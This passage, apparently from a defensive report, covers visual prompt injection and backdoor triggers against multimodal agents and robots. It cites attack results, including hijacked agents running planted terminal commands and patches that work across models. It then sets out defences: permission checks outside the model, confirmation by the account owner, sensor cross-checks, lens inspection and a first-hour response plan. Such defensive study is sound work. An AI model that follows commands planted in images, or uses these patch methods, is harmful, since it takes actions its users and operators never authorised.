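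The fall from 84.5 to 20.3 per cent shows that software around a model can stop many attacks, but nobody designed these obstacles as defences. Attacks failed because the agent clicked in the wrong place, wrote an explanation instead of a command, or returned to its original task. A more capable agent would make fewer such mistakes and might carry out the attacker's command more reliably.

The patches also depended on their position. A patch produced the command in 11 of 12 tests at the trained position, but failed in all 96 tests at eight other positions. An agent could shift or rescale each screenshot at random, but an attacker who knew this could optimise the patch over many positions. Aichberger and colleagues' patches already worked on unseen requests and screen layouts.

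All the harmless tasks in *AgentHijack* required a terminal, so every agent already had the permission the attack needed. An agent without terminal access couldn't have run any of the planted commands.

### Checks outside the model

Suppose a pattern makes the camera assistant write the function call that deletes the administrator's account. Ordinary software can stand between the model and the account system. Let $u$ be the request of a signed-in user, $P(u)$ the set of actions that fixed rules allow for it, and $a$ the action the model proposes. The software carries out $a$ only if

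$$a \in P(u).$$

The rules don't depend on the image, so no pattern in it can add an action to the allowed set $P(u)$. This holds for any trigger, including a border of any colour, whereas a certificate covers only small perturbations. But a pattern can still affect which allowed action the model takes, and if the user has asked the assistant to tidy up old accounts, deletion may be allowed.

The strictest rule is to give the assistant no deletion tool, which a household camera is unlikely to need. Where deletion is necessary, a person can confirm it. Ordinary software should generate the confirmation request from the command itself, since a hijacked model might describe the deletion as saving a photograph. The request should go to the account owner's phone, because in AnyDoor's scenario the person in front of the camera is the attacker and would approve it.

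*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports putting such checks outside the model. An automated attacker adapted its text prompts over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from nine defended configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code checked each answer before delivery and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the attacks used text and a known secret is easier to recognise than a harmful command.

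Operators can also keep untrusted pictures away from the part of the system that issues commands. One model could read the picture and fill in a form with fixed choices, such as whether there is a knife on the table. A second model would then plan the action from only the user's request and the form. A free-text box would defeat this protection, because a planted command could pass through it. Aichberger and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, a similar check in which a verifier receives only the user's request and the proposed action. The verifier should flag a terminal command proposed in the middle of a request to summarise social media posts.

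Robots are harder to restrict because a harmful movement can consist of ordinary ones. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a single physical patch designed to work on robot models that the attacker hasn't seen. A list of permitted actions can't exclude moving the arm left, but a separate controller can limit the arm's speed, force and reach.

The robot's sensors provide another check. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) found that one adversarial patch created robot-like features in the model's vision, as if a second robot were in the scene. The joint sensors measure the real arm's position, and a picture can't change their readings. If the camera data conflicts with the joint readings, the controller can stop the arm.

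### Harms that permissions can't stop

These limits work on harms that need an action by the system. They do much less when the answer itself is the harm.

| Planted response | Useful limit | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an account | No deletion tool, or confirmation by the owner | Very little, unless the owner approves it |
| Send private files | No access to the files, or a fixed list of recipients | Send the wrong file to an approved recipient |
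| Buy a product | Spending limit and confirmation | Steer the choice within the limit |
| Move a robot arm | Caps on speed, force and reach | Spoil the task with permitted movements |
| Recommend a share | None on the advice itself | Persuade the user to buy it elsewhere |
| Misread a medicine label | Independent check, such as a barcode | Mislead a user who skips the check |

*The limits and remaining harms are reasoned assessments, not experimental results.*

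When an attack slants the model's advice, the user carries out the harmful action, such as a purchase. A confirmation window doesn't help, because a user who believes the recommendation will approve the purchase. Operators can leave the picture out when a question doesn't need it, or show sources that the user can check. For questions about the picture itself, operators still depend on the imperfect defences of the model and its input.

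### Controlling how pictures arrive

Limiting who can touch the camera assistant's lens, and checking the lens on a schedule, would help keep an attacker's pattern from reaching the model. Staff could hold a printed test card in front of the camera each morning and compare the frame with a stored one. A film on the lens should show up as a difference, though changes in lighting might hide a faint one.

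If an attacker can put something in the room, inspections should cover unfamiliar objects, posters and screens within the camera's view as well as the lens. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a universal pattern on a sphere, meant to make a robot fail when the sphere is in its workspace. The attacker computes the pattern using only the model's outputs.

Operators can check where a digital picture came from. A digital signature can show that a known camera or publisher produced the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the pixels are harmless. An attacker can sign a perturbed photograph, and a genuine camera will sign frames altered by a patterned film on its lens. Signatures are most useful when the assistant accepts pictures from only a few trusted sources. An agent that browses the open web can't be so selective, but it can label each part of a screenshot by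 its source, and operators can withdraw its riskier permissions on unfamiliar pages. *AgentHijack* also recommends source labels, along with alerts when an image on a controlled page changes unexpectedly.

### The first hour after finding a trigger

The plan below starts with the model's permissions, because the attacker may already have prepared a second trigger phrase. The proposed timings are for a small team with one camera.

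| Minutes | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Turn off tools that delete, send, buy or move anything. | Evidence: *AgentHijack* changed real files, and checks outside the model withstood text attacks. |
| 5–10 | Save the frames, questions, answers, proposed commands and logs. | Proposal, which *AgentHijack* also recommends. |
| 10–15 | Silently remove the phrase and its variants from questions. | Evidence that variants can work; removing them silently is a proposal. |
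| 15–25 | Try the question with a clean picture, then try the suspicious picture on a fresh copy of the model. | Proposal. |
| 25–40 | Inspect or replace the camera, or block the picture's source. | Proposal. |
| 40–50 | Search for the planted response, reverse any commands and warn affected users. | Proposal. |
| 50–60 | Add random noise or switch to a model with a different encoder, then test it on the saved picture. | Evidence of partial protection, but not against an attacker with full knowledge. |

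The team should save the frames before anyone cleans the lens, because wiping off the film could destroy the only copy of the pattern. If the camera controls a robot that could hurt someone, the team should stop the robot first.

Retraining can wait until the test on a fresh copy shows whether the weights are suspect. The team can restore tools one at a time after closing the route. If it can't find the route, or if strangers can still reach the camera, it should leave the dangerous tools off.
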